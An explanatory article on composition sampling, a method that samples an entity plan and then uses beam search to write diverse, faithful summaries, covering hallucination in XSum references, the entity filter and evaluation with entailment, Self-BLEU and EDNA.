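# Composition sampling: generating diverse and faithful text by sampling a plan first

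## Why is it hard to get several different summaries that are all faithful?

Composition sampling is a method for generating several different texts from one input with a language model, such as five summaries of the same news article. The model first draws a short plan at random, which lists the names, dates and numbers that the text will mention. A search then looks for the most probable text for that plan. Narayan, Simões and five colleagues at Google proposed the method in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation* (2022).

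Summarization is a kind of conditional generation, the task of producing a text from a given input. It often has no single right answer, because people disagree about what belongs in a summary. Kryściński and colleagues, in *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), gave annotators a news article and asked them to summarize whatever they thought most important. When a sentence needed three votes to count as important, the average article had only 0.627 important sentences. A more constrained version of the task raised the figure to 1.392. People also disagree when the topic is narrower. For *ASPECTNEWS* (2021), five crowd workers per article selected the sentences relevant to one aspect of the story, and all five agreed on only 6.8% of the sentences.

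One passage can also lead to many different questions. For example, a passage in SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions, explains that the Premier of Victoria leads the party or coalition with the most seats in the Legislative Assembly. If the answer has to be "most seats", one can ask what a party needs for its leader to become Premier, or what the Premier's party has in the Assembly. The passage also covers who holds the office and what the cabinet runs, so one can ask about those facts too.

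An editor may want three summaries of a document to choose from, and a teacher may want ten questions about it. These alternatives are useful only if each one is faithful, meaning that the document supports everything in it. It is easy to generate varied texts, or a single text that is fairly faithful, but hard to generate several texts that are both varied and faithful.

### From probabilities to text

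The models here are encoder-decoders. The encoder turns the document *d* into vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The decoder then writes the output from left to right. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁; d), which is the chance that token sᵢ comes next, given the tokens already written and the document. The probability of a whole summary is the product of these:

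p(s | d) = p(s₁ | d) × p(s₂ | s₁; d) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁; d)

The model supplies only the probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoding method, turns them into text, and the same model can produce very different text with different decoding methods.

The simplest procedure takes the most probable token at every step, but this can miss a more probable text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a summary can open with "Chelsea" at probability 0.5 or "Eden" at 0.4. The most probable token after "Chelsea" has probability 0.4, while "Hazard" follows "Eden" at 0.95. The procedure picks "Chelsea" and gets a two-token opening with probability 0.20, missing "Eden Hazard" at 0.38. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete text it finds, so a beam of two would have found "Eden Hazard". Narayan and colleagues use a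 beam of eight. Beam search can still miss the most probable text, since searching all possible texts is infeasible.

*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), still rates beam search as a good fit for translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, but notes that it lacks diversity. Beam search returns the same text each time it runs on the same article, and the lower-ranked candidates in the beam tend to resemble the top one.

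Nucleus sampling brings in chance. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed drawing each token at random from the "nucleus", the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a chosen threshold p. Here is a toy case with five possible next tokens and p = 0.95:

| Token | Probability | Running total | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
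| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.619 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.258 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.082 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.041 |
| E | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0 |

The three most likely tokens have a total probability of only 0.93, so the nucleus must include a fourth. The method sets E's probability to zero, divides the other four by 0.97 so that they sum to one, and samples a token from them. If A's probability had been 0.96, the nucleus would have contained only A, and the method would always have chosen it.

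Some sampling methods exclude the least likely tokens because of what Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary that make no sense at a given point. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that sampling from the full distribution soon picks one.

### One bad draw is enough

The cut does not remove every bad token, and a summary involves many draws. Suppose each draw independently has a 1% chance of producing a token that the document doesn't support. A 60-token summary then has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, chance of containing at least one such token, and the chance that five summaries all avoid them is about 5%. Real error rates vary from token to token, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a small chance of error at each step can add up to a large one over a paragraph.

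Narayan and colleagues give an example from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with bullet-point highlights as reference summaries. In the article, the footballers Eden Hazard and Santi Cazorla are each about to play their hundredth Premier League match, and reporters from Sportsmail, the *Daily Mail*'s sports desk, choose which of the two they prefer to watch. Beam search produces a sound summary, but only one. It covers the players' milestone, their influence since moving to London, and the reporters' choice. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 produces two different summaries, but both contain errors. One says that "Sportsmail's hovercraft reporters" make the choice, and the other garbles Cazorla's name as "Santi Cazor halibut".

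"Halibut" could be sampled only because it was in the nucleus, so the more probable tokens must have had a combined probability below 95%. Sampling also has no way to remove the word later, whereas beam search can drop a partial text that turns out badly.

The fish is easy to spot, but the same summary also says the two players set "new records", when the article describes a milestone, and names Anna Coren as one of the people choosing. The article, as Narayan and colleagues reprint it, includes Dominic King among its reporters but not Anna Coren, and a reader who had not seen it would have no reason to doubt her name.

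In their 2022 paper, Narayan and colleagues call such output degenerate, meaning that it is unfaithful to its input or inconsistent with it. Holtzman and colleagues use the word for the generic, repetitive or awkward text that beam search produces in open-ended generation, where a model continues a story or a web page and many continuations are plausible. When they had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They traced such loops to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Nucleus sampling largely fixed that problem, but it causes the unfaithfulness that Narayan and colleagues describe. The two findings are compatible. Holtzman and colleagues observed that repetition and blandness matter less in summarization, where the input limits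 what can come next, and that beam search is the usual choice there.

### References that are themselves unfaithful

Bad draws cause only part of the problem, and the training data causes the rest. To see how, we need to distinguish faithful summaries from factual ones. A summary is faithful if its document supports it and factual if it is true of the world, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article will repeat the mistake.

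In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) use "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the document does not support. Their example is a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model opened its summary with "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination, a misuse of material from the input, because the article mentions Khan only as the likely rival candidate. Another model wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic hallucination because no Nigel appears in the article. A third summary dated the election to 2016, which is factual but unfaithful because the date is correct but missing from the article.

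Researchers disagree about whether a summarizer should be allowed to add a fact like "2016". Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing it if the added facts are true and improve the summary. The composition sampling paper, which shares two authors with theirs, uses a stricter rule. Its annotators called a summary entirely faithful only if the document fully supported it or a reader could infer it from the document. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still separates language model hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types.

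To count hallucinations, Maynez and colleagues took 500 test articles from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. Three annotators read each article alongside its reference summary and summaries from four models. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word of it. The models' rates ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%, and the rate for the reference summaries, which BBC journalists had written, was 76.9%. Extrinsic hallucinations, meaning added information, appeared in 73.1% of the reference summaries, and intrinsic ones appeared in 7.4%.

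*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) describes how XSum uses the bold introductory text at the top of a BBC article as the summary of the rest. The introduction often gives a full name or date that the text below doesn't need to repeat. The remaining text then doesn't support those details, even though the journalist didn't make them up.

Training then raises the probability of each token in the reference summary, including tokens that nothing in the document could predict. A model can learn from this that such a sentence usually has a first name in it, so it supplies one. Narayan and colleagues show the result on a story about a football transfer. The article has only "Leahy, 24", while the reference has Luke Leahy on a two-year contract. Even with beam search, PEGASUS, a Google summarization model, wrote "Paddy Leahy" and a three-year deal. Five rounds of nucleus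 sampling produced five different summaries, with the first names Adam, Matt, Tyrone, Jason and Chris, and much of the difference between them was invented.

Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, so guesses of this kind are mostly wrong. A better cut-off can't catch them either, because "Matt" is a probable word at that point. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every drawn token has a nonzero true probability, which roughly means that a person might have written it there. On XSum, this guarantee doesn't rule out guessed first names, because people did write first names in those positions.

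CNN/DailyMail suffers less. About 17% of the words in its reference summaries are absent from the article, against 36% in XSum.

The 2020 figures come from models that are tiny by present standards, and recent models do much better on some tests. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) measured a narrower fault, true statements that a model could not have derived from the data it was given, and found average rates of zero for most models and below 5% for the rest. But unsupported content was still the main failure in the 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that Williams (2026) examined in *Faithful by Design*. *Thomson* (2026) reuses 1,250 items from the XSum annotations to test whether a model can tell a hallucinated summary from a faithful one.

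### An earlier attempt: focus sampling

A year before composition sampling, *Focus Attention* (Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) proposed focus sampling, which was meant to produce varied summaries by randomizing the vocabulary instead of drawing each word at random. An extra component in the model scores every token by how well it fits the document's topic, and training raises the scores of words in the reference summaries. To write one summary, the method draws k tokens at random according to the scores, adds a few hundred of the most frequent tokens so that words like "the" stay available, and gives all other tokens a probability of zero. Beam search then writes the summary using the remaining tokens. Drawing a new vocabulary may lead to a different summary.

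At k = 10,000, ten Focus sampling attempts per article gave on average only 2.77 different summaries with a model built on PEGASUS and 1.61 with one built on RoBERTa, another pretrained model. Nucleus sampling gave 9.99. Focus sampling did stay closer to the source: its entailment score, an automatic estimate of faithfulness, was 33.6 with the PEGASUS-based model, compared with 23.2 for nucleus sampling. However, a single beam-search summary with the full vocabulary scored 44.8.

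Tuning k trades diversity against faithfulness. Large vocabularies overlap heavily from one draw to the next, so beam search keeps producing the same sentence, while small ones lack words that the summary needs. Aralikatte and colleagues tested the effect of small vocabularies by restricting the RoBERTa-based model to its k highest-scoring tokens, with no random draw. Its entailment score was 27.1 at k = 50 and 40.7 at k = 10,000. Narayan and colleagues judged the method very sensitive to k, with larger values improving quality but reducing diversity.

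Even 10,000 tokens can be too few to spell a proper name correctly. In the transfer story, focus sampling turned the club Walsall into "Welsall" and Falkirk into "Falkock", and gave Leahy the first name "Adebayu". Presumably the tokens needed for the right names had not been sampled, so beam search could only build similar names from the tokens it had.

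## How does composition sampling work?

Composition sampling needs a model that writes a plan before it writes the text. Narayan and colleagues used FROST, a summarization model that some of them had introduced a year earlier in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021). FROST's plan, called an entity chain, lists the names, dates and numbers in the order they will appear in the summary.

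### Teaching a model to plan

A tagging program automatically builds the chain for each reference summary in the training data from the entities it finds there. For example, the human-written summary of the Hazard and Cazorla article has five sentences. The first contributes "Chelsea" and "Eden Hazard" to the chain, the second contributes "Santi Cazorla", "Arsenal" and "Burnley", and so on to the last, which contributes only "Sportsmail". A separator marks where each sentence ends.

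FROST learns to write the chain and then the summary as one long output, with one marker in front of the chain and another in front of the summary. The same decoder writes both. If *c* is a chain of m tokens, *s* a summary of n tokens and *d* the document, the model's probabilities are

p(c | d) = p(c₁ | d) × p(c₂ | c₁; d) × … × p(cₘ | c₁, …, cₘ₋₁; d)

p(s | c, d) = p(s₁ | c; d) × p(s₂ | s₁; c; d) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁; c; d)

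Training raises the product of the two probabilities for the reference chains and summaries. The model therefore learns which entities a summary of a document is likely to mention and how to write a summary around a given list of entities. It can still read the document while it writes the summary, so the chain doesn't have to contain all the content.

FROST starts from PEGASUS, a model that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained to write whole sentences that had been removed from web pages and news articles. They removed the sentences that overlapped most in wording with the rest of the document, on the theory that these are the closest thing to a summary in an ordinary document. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues continued this training with an entity chain in front of the missing sentences, then trained the model on summarization datasets in the same format.

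### The procedure

To produce several summaries of one document, composition sampling goes through these steps:

1. Draw an entity chain from p(c | d), one token at a time, by nucleus sampling with p = 0.95.
2. Optionally, delete from the chain whatever the document doesn't contain.
3. Give the chain to the decoder as though the decoder had just written it, and use beam search with a beam of eight to look for the summary that maximizes p(s | c, d).
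4. Keep the summary, throw away the chain, and start again from step 1.

Narayan and colleagues repeat the steps five times per document. Only step 1 is random, so if two rounds draw the same chain, beam search returns the same summary. There can therefore never be more distinct summaries than distinct chains.

The same FROST model also works with other decoding methods. Using beam search for both the chain and the summary gives the same result every time. Using nucleus sampling for both gives varied chains, but it also draws every word of the summary at random, which can introduce errors. Narayan and colleagues give the example of a chain about Anna Pavlovna, a Russian who became queen consort of the Netherlands. The chain has her name right, but nucleus sampling then calls her "Anna Petrovna" in the summary, while beam search, working from the same chain, keeps "Pavlovna".

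Composition sampling requires no additional training, and the 2022 experiments used the FROST models that Google had already released. However, it only works with summarizers that have learned to write chains.

### Five signings for Walsall

An article about Leahy's transfer from Falkirk to Walsall, which never gives the player's first name, shows what each step contributes. Narayan and colleagues print five summaries of it from nucleus sampling and five from composition sampling. Both sets use the same five chains, so any difference between the sets must come from how each method wrote the text.

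The chains give the player's name as Rory, Liam, Wade, Todd and Greg Leahy. When nucleus sampling is also used to write the text, one summary opens with the words "dawned on Walsall" and describes Rory as joining on a season-long loan. Another describes Wade as joining for an undisclosed fee, although the article describes a free transfer. Beam search removes the loan, the fee and the stray opening. Its summary "Walsall have signed defender Rory Leahy from Falkirk" is correct except for the first name.

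It keeps the other four invented names too. In FROST's training data, everything in the chain appears in the summary, so the model learns to copy the chain into the text, including any mistakes. Using beam search for the chain as well wouldn't have helped, because the most probable chain it finds contains "Liam Leahy". Composition sampling protects the text from errors caused by unlucky sampling, but it doesn't prevent the guessing that models learn from XSum's references.

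### The entity filter

This is the reason for the optional step 2. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues had already pointed out that a chain is easy to inspect and edit before the model writes anything. Their filter deletes the parts of a predicted chain that are missing from the input. The later paper calls FROST with this filter FROST++. Applied to the five Walsall chains, it gives the following:

| Sampled chain | Chain after the filter | Summary from the filtered chain |
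|---|---|---|
| Walsall, Rory Leahy, Falkirk | Walsall, Leahy, Falkirk | Walsall have signed defender Leahy from Falkirk. |
| Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy | Walsall, Falkirk, Leahy | Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer. |
| Falkirk, Wade Leahy, Walsall | Falkirk, Leahy, Walsall | Falkirk defender Leahy has joined Walsall on a free transfer. |
| Walsall, Todd Leahy, Scottish Championship, Falkirk | Walsall, Leahy, Scottish, Falkirk | Walsall have signed defender Leahy from Scottish side Falkirk. |
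| Walsall, Greg Leahy, Scottish Championship, Falkirk, two | Walsall, Leahy, Scottish, Falkirk | Walsall have signed defender Leahy from Scottish side Falkirk. |

The invented names are gone, and the article supports all five summaries. But the last two chains differed only in a first name and the number "two", so removing those made the chains identical, and the five draws now give four different summaries.

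The filter also removed some true details. The original BBC article, *Luke Leahy*, opens by saying that Walsall have signed Luke Leahy on a two-year contract from a Scottish Championship side. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary, so it wasn't in the model's input. "Two" and "Championship" were correct guesses, but the filter removed both. It would also have removed "Luke", though none of the five chains contained it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such details "factual hallucinations". The filter checks words only against the document, so it can't distinguish a correct name like "Luke" from an incorrect one like "Rory". Removing both is right when the summary has to be faithful to the document.

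Even so, the filter only modestly improved how faithful people found the summaries. Narayan and colleagues compared single beam-search summaries from FROST and FROST++ on 50 XSum articles whose reference summaries mention entities that don't appear in the article. With the filter, the entailment score rose from 0.37 to 0.44, and the average human faithfulness rating rose from 2.63 to 2.78 on a four-point scale.

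The summaries also became less similar to the references, as expected, since the references contain names that the filter deletes. Narayan and colleagues report that ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in wording with the reference, fell from 39.76 to 37.20 on the full XSum test set. On CNN/DailyMail, where most of the entities in a reference appear in the article, it barely changed (42.01 to 41.99).

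One likely reason human readers noticed so little is that the filter checks words, not statements. Another of the 2022 paper's examples is a *Daily Mail* story about Nick Clegg, then leader of the Liberal Democrats, who gave a television interview with his wife in their kitchen. One sampled chain contained the nonsense name "Lib Demaceae", and beam search produced a sentence in which the small kitchen of "Lib Demaceae" is criticized. The filter shortened the name to "Lib", and the new sentence had David Cameron inviting cameras into the Lib Dem leader's country kitchen. Both politicians appear in the article, but the sentence is false, because in the article Cameron invites the cameras into his own home.

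The filter worked better on another chain for the same story. That chain contained an unexplained "bestseller", which led to a sentence about "bestseller's row over Miliband's small kitchen". After the filter deleted the word, beam search generated a sentence saying that people had mocked the Labour leader Ed Miliband for posing with his wife in his kitchen, which matches the article.

The matching seems quite literal. In the Clegg example, the filter kept "Lib Dem" in one chain but shortened "Lib Dems" to "Lib" in another. It also dropped "Couple", which appears in the article only in lowercase.

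### Is a chain easier to predict than a summary?

Narayan and colleagues randomize the chain rather than the text because they hypothesize that p(c | d) is much easier to learn than p(s | d). If so, a model can sample a chain with more confidence than a whole summary.

The paper's direct evidence for this is one example, the human-written summary of the Hazard and Cazorla article. A model without planning gave the summary a negative log-likelihood of 121.18, and a planning model gave the summary's chain 46.95. A lower number means a more probable sequence. But negative log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so every extra token adds to it. The chain leaves out most of the words in the summary, so its total would be much lower even if its tokens were just as hard to predict.

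A fair comparison needs per-token figures, which the paper almost provides. It gives "perplexities" of 1.48 for the summary without a plan, 1.15 for the summary given the chain, and 1.16 for the chain and summary together. For the summary's entities alone, they are 1.36 without a plan and 0.24 with one.

That last number can't be a perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the standard definition, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. That average is never below zero, so perplexity is never below one. The paper most likely reports the averages themselves, without taking the exponential. The summary's length fits this reading. Dividing 121.18 by 1.48 gives about 82 tokens, which is reasonable for 58 words because punctuation adds tokens and some names are split into several. If 1.48 were a true perplexity, the average would be ln 1.48,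 or about 0.39, and the summary would need about 309 tokens.

If the figures are averages, we can estimate the one that is missing:

- The summary given its chain comes to 82 × 1.15, or about 94.
- Adding 46.95 for the chain makes about 141 in all.
- At 1.16 per token, that is about 122 tokens, of which about 40 belong to the chain.
- The chain's average is therefore 46.95 / 40, or about 1.2 per token.

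The chain seems easier to predict than the unplanned summary, at 1.2 against 1.48. That gap is about a fifth, smaller than the three-fifths implied by the totals in the paper.

The figure for entities is low, at 0.24, because the model only has to copy them from the chain. "Cazorla", for example, is already in the chain when the model writes it in the summary. Much of the difficulty has moved into the chain. In this example, the chain and summary together come to about 141, compared with 121 for the summary alone.

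A simpler argument for sampling the chain, which doesn't depend on the hypothesis, is that a chain needs fewer random draws. If each draw again has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 56% over 82 tokens and about 33% over 40.

The real risk per draw may well be higher in a chain, because a chain consists almost entirely of names and numbers, which the models tend to invent. The Hazard article is a favourable case, since it supplies nearly all the entities that the summary needs. In the Walsall story the model had to guess the first name, and its guess, "Rory", would have been wrong at any level of confidence. Narayan and colleagues don't report separate likelihoods for chains on XSum, which would be a harder test of the hypothesis.

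They do give averages for whole outputs on 50 XSum articles. Under nucleus sampling, the average was 0.83 per token for FROST and 1.47 for PEGASUS, which fits the idea that planning makes a model more confident. But FROST's figure covers both the chain and the summary, so it includes the names that the model only had to copy.

### Do different chains give different summaries?

The method also assumes that if two chains differ, the most probable summaries for them are "bound to be diverse", as Narayan and colleagues write. Their Walsall example is a counterexample. After filtering, the first three chains contain the same three names in different orders, and two of the resulting summaries differ only in how they word the news that Falkirk's Leahy has gone to Walsall on a free transfer.

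Narayan, Zhao and colleagues noted in 2021 that changing the order of the entities can produce an equivalent summary. *μPLAN* (2023), which used entity plans to summarize documents in one language for readers of another, also found that shuffling the entities in a plan made little difference to its scores. If the order carries little information, some of the variety among sampled chains is wasted.

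The decoder has learned to use the entities in its chain, but it can leave some out or add others. In the Clegg story, three of the five unfiltered summaries mention the couple's £1.5 million home, although that figure is in none of the chains. Four of the five say the couple invited cameras into their kitchen. Beam search looks for the most probable text each time, so it tends to add the same details where the chain doesn't specify them.

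Still, the chain has a strong influence. When Narayan, Zhao and colleagues replaced FROST's own chain with that of the reference summary, the summaries followed it closely. Chains with different entities can also change what a summary covers. For the Hazard and Cazorla article, one sampled chain included "2012" and the other "Sportsmail". Both summaries report the two players' hundredth appearances and their influence since moving to London. The first adds the year of the move, and the second adds that Sportsmail's reporters choose between them.

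## Are the outputs both diverse and faithful?

Narayan and colleagues concluded that people find summaries from composition sampling as faithful as the best ones from beam search. The human ratings support this only for the version with the entity filter, which often produces the same XSum summary more than once.

### How the experiments worked

The paper reports only ROUGE, the overlap in wording with the reference summaries, on the full test sets of XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Its other scores come from 50 articles per dataset, drawn at random from those whose reference summary mentions an entity that the article doesn't. Models struggle to stay faithful on such articles, so these scores are probably lower than an unrestricted random sample would give. Each sampling method generated five summaries per article, and the paper reports averages over the five.

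Three people rated each summary's faithfulness as 1 (entirely unfaithful), 2 (somewhat unfaithful), 3 (somewhat faithful) or 4 (entirely faithful). To rate diversity, three people compared two summaries of the same article without seeing the article. A pair scored 1 if the two summaries meant the same thing, 2 if they presented the same information differently, 3 if one of them introduced a new concept or two, and 4 if both introduced new concepts. Narayan and colleagues collected diversity ratings only for XSum, where each summary is a single sentence, and left longer summaries for future work.

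### More faithful, less diverse

These are the XSum results for FROST:

| Method | Faithfulness | Diversity | Different summaries out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 2.11 | 3.08 | 5.0 |
| Composition sampling | 2.37 | 2.73 | 4.7 |
| Composition sampling with filter | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Beam search | 2.63 | – | – |
| Beam search with filter | 2.78 | – | – |

The first two methods draw the chain at random, so they differ only in how they write the text. Using beam search for the text raises faithfulness by 0.26 and lowers diversity by 0.35. The filter raises faithfulness by another 0.38, more than half of the total gain, and lowers diversity by another 0.48.

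Without the filter, composition sampling is clearly less faithful than beam search (2.37 against 2.63). With the filter, it scores 2.75, which is about level with filtered beam search but still below "somewhat faithful", though these were hard articles. Five draws with the filter give only 3.5 different summaries on average. The diversity rating of 2.25 is closer to "the same information presented differently" than to "a new concept or two".

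Some of the diversity lost to the filter was worthless because it came from invented details. The raters couldn't see the article, so they couldn't know that "Rory Leahy" and "Liam Leahy" were two guesses at the same footballer's name, and they may well have counted the difference as new information. The paper doesn't measure how much of the drop from 2.73 to 2.25 comes from losing invented details and how much from losing real ones.

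Focus sampling, the earlier method that randomizes the vocabulary, did worst on both scales, with 1.88 for faithfulness and 1.84 for diversity.

The results look better on CNN/DailyMail. Faithfulness was 3.08 for nucleus sampling with FROST, 3.45 for composition sampling and 3.89 for composition sampling with the filter. Beam search scored 3.74 without the filter and 3.94 with it. The filter again added more than the switch to beam search did. It also caused few repeats, with an average of 4.9 different summaries out of five, presumably because these summaries are longer and the articles contain most of the names they need. But without human diversity ratings, we don't know how different a reader would find them.

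Sampling also moves the summaries away from the references. On the full test sets, FROST's ROUGE-L scores were:

| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 39.76 | 42.01 |
| Nucleus sampling | 32.49 | 35.49 |
| Composition sampling | 36.98 | 38.69 |
| Composition sampling with filter | 35.89 | 39.28 |

Composition sampling lowers ROUGE scores by at most about half as much as nucleus sampling does. Any method that produces varied summaries will lose some ROUGE, because a good summary scores lower if it covers something the reference left out. Narayan and colleagues therefore also scored the best of five summaries on Multi-News, a dataset in which each summary covers several articles. The best composition sample averaged 24.96 in ROUGE-L, against 22.49 for FROST's single beam-search summary and 23.03 for the best nucleus sample. This shows that the five samples often include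 a better summary, but picking it out this way requires the reference.

### The missing comparison

After sampling a chain, the model can write the text by nucleus sampling or beam search, with or without filtering the chain first. Narayan and colleagues tested three of these four combinations. They didn't test nucleus sampling with a filtered chain, so we can't tell how much beam search still contributes once the filter is on.

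If the filter helped nucleus sampling as much as it helped composition sampling, filtered nucleus sampling would score about 2.49 for faithfulness on XSum and 3.52 on CNN/DailyMail, slightly ahead of unfiltered composition sampling on both. Its diversity on XSum would be about 2.60. The real faithfulness scores could easily be lower, since nucleus sampling can put an invented name into the text after the filter has removed it from the chain. Still, this is an obvious experiment, and it needed no new model.

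The paper also omits a simpler baseline that wouldn't require a planning model. This baseline would draw extra nucleus samples from an ordinary summarizer and discard any that contain unsupported names.

### What do the automatic scores measure?

The paper measures faithfulness automatically with an entailment score, the probability a classifier gives for entailment between the document and the summary. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The classifier is BERT-Large, an older Google language model, which Narayan and colleagues trained further on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither. The score presumably measures whether the document entails the summary, the direction used in *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of faithfulness measures. The paper describes it as the summary entailing the document, but one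 sentence can hardly entail a whole article.

To measure diversity, the paper compares every pair of the five summaries. Self-BLEU is the average overlap in short word sequences, on a scale from 0 to 100. Self-Entailment is the average probability, from the same classifier, that one summary entails another. Lower values on either measure mean more diversity.

EDNA combines faithfulness and diversity in one number. If E is the entailment score and S is Self-Entailment, then

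EDNA = 2 × E × (1 − S) / (E + 1 − S)

This is the harmonic mean of E and 1 − S. It stays close to the smaller of the two, so a method can't make up for unfaithful summaries by making them very varied.

| Method | XSum: E | XSum: S | XSum: EDNA | CNN/DailyMail: E | CNN/DailyMail: S | CNN/DailyMail: EDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus (PEGASUS) | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
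| Nucleus (FROST) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Composition | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Composition with filter | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

Filtered composition sampling does best on both datasets. Without the filter, composition sampling ties with nucleus sampling from PEGASUS on XSum and does worse on CNN/DailyMail. The CNN/DailyMail result contradicts the human raters, who gave composition sampling 3.45 for faithfulness and nucleus sampling 3.08, whereas the classifier ranked nucleus sampling higher.

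EDNA has another problem on CNN/DailyMail, where it mostly repeats the entailment score because Self-Entailment is close to zero for every method. Switching FROST from nucleus to composition sampling raised Self-BLEU from 29.60 to 58.60, but Self-Entailment only from 0.03 to 0.04. A summary of several sentences entails another only if it supports everything in the other, so one extra detail is enough to make two summaries count as different. Of the five filtered summaries of the Clegg kitchen interview, for example, four mention the couple drinking wine and three mention the "balance of power" in the marriage. The summaries are different combinations of a few facts, and an editor might not find them very diverse.

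On XSum, Self-Entailment also counts contradictions as diversity. "Walsall have signed defender Rory Leahy" doesn't entail the same sentence about Liam Leahy, so a method that invents a new first name each time gets a good diversity score. The faithfulness half of EDNA should lower the score for invented names, but only if the classifier detects them.

Narayan and colleagues compared the scores with the human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. EDNA had a correlation of 0.482 with faithfulness but only 0.174 with diversity. Entailment alone did better on faithfulness, at 0.588. Self-BLEU and Self-Entailment, both reversed so that higher means more varied, did better on diversity, at 0.880 and 0.771. Reporting the two qualities separately therefore seems more informative than using EDNA.

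For filtered composition sampling on XSum, the table reports an EDNA of 0.35, although the harmonic mean of 0.43 and 0.60 is 0.50. This is probably because the paper computes EDNA for each article and then averages. For example, if one article has E = 0.8 and 1 − S = 0.2, and another has the values swapped, both averages are 0.5, which would give an EDNA of 0.5, but each article scores only 0.32. If so, the gap suggests that E and 1 − S were often far apart for the same article, meaning that many articles may have had summaries that were faithful or varied, but not both.

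### Can an entailment classifier judge faithfulness?

Maynez and colleagues used the same kind of classifier in 2020 and found that its scores had a correlation of 0.431 with human judgments of faithfulness on XSum, far better than the 0.162 for ROUGE-L. They also warned that it was "not optimal" for this purpose, because Multi-NLI pairs one sentence with another, while a summarizer's input is a whole article.

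Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) showed in *SummaC* that this mismatch matters a lot. They tested how well classifiers separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing scores 50%. A Multi-NLI classifier that read the whole document and the whole summary at once scored 56.4%. Accuracy rose to 73.5% when they compared two document sentences at a time with one summary sentence and trained a small extra layer to combine the results. In one example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary had no support in the document, yet a classifier gave the full summary a 0.91 probability of entailment. The last sentence alone scored no more than 0.04 against any single document sentence.

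Adding a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia edits to the training data also raised the score for whole texts from 56.4% to 72.1%. In *TRUE*, an 11-billion-parameter classifier did better than a smaller version of the same model, but it still missed subtle errors. For example, one source text described "philately" as the English version of a French word, and the text under test called it a French word. The three best measures in the comparison, including this classifier, all missed the difference.

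Results on older summaries can make a measure look better than it is. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), Tang, Goyal and colleagues sorted summaries by the age of the model that produced them. One of the SummaC methods had a balanced accuracy of 76.3% on CNN/DailyMail summaries from the oldest models, but 63.3% on those from PEGASUS and two similar models. Its balanced accuracy on XSum summaries from those newer models was 56.1%. FROST is built on PEGASUS, so the figures for the newer models are the relevant ones here.

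Researchers now use entailment more carefully. *PrefixNLI* (2025) checks each summary sentence separately against the whole source, using a purpose-built 7-billion-parameter model, and reports the share of sentences that pass. But in *Faithful by Design*, an entailment score had a correlation of just 0.304 with human ratings of faithfulness across 51 clinical trial summaries, and it tracked unsupported claims worst of all. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that such measures are often even more brittle on long documents than on short ones. *GauntletScore* (2026) notes that a checker can have good overall accuracy and still miss many unsupported claims.

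All this makes the human ratings the best evidence in the 2022 paper. But in longer summaries, people may forgive one bad sentence among several good ones. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared the results with human labels for the whole summary. On two of four benchmarks, for all five models, the human labels matched the average of the sentence judgments better than they matched the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The pattern was weaker on CNN/DailyMail, where all five models objected to the same sentence in only 2% of the summaries that people had called faithful. So the score of 3.89 may be too high, but probably not by much.

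### True names in a false sentence

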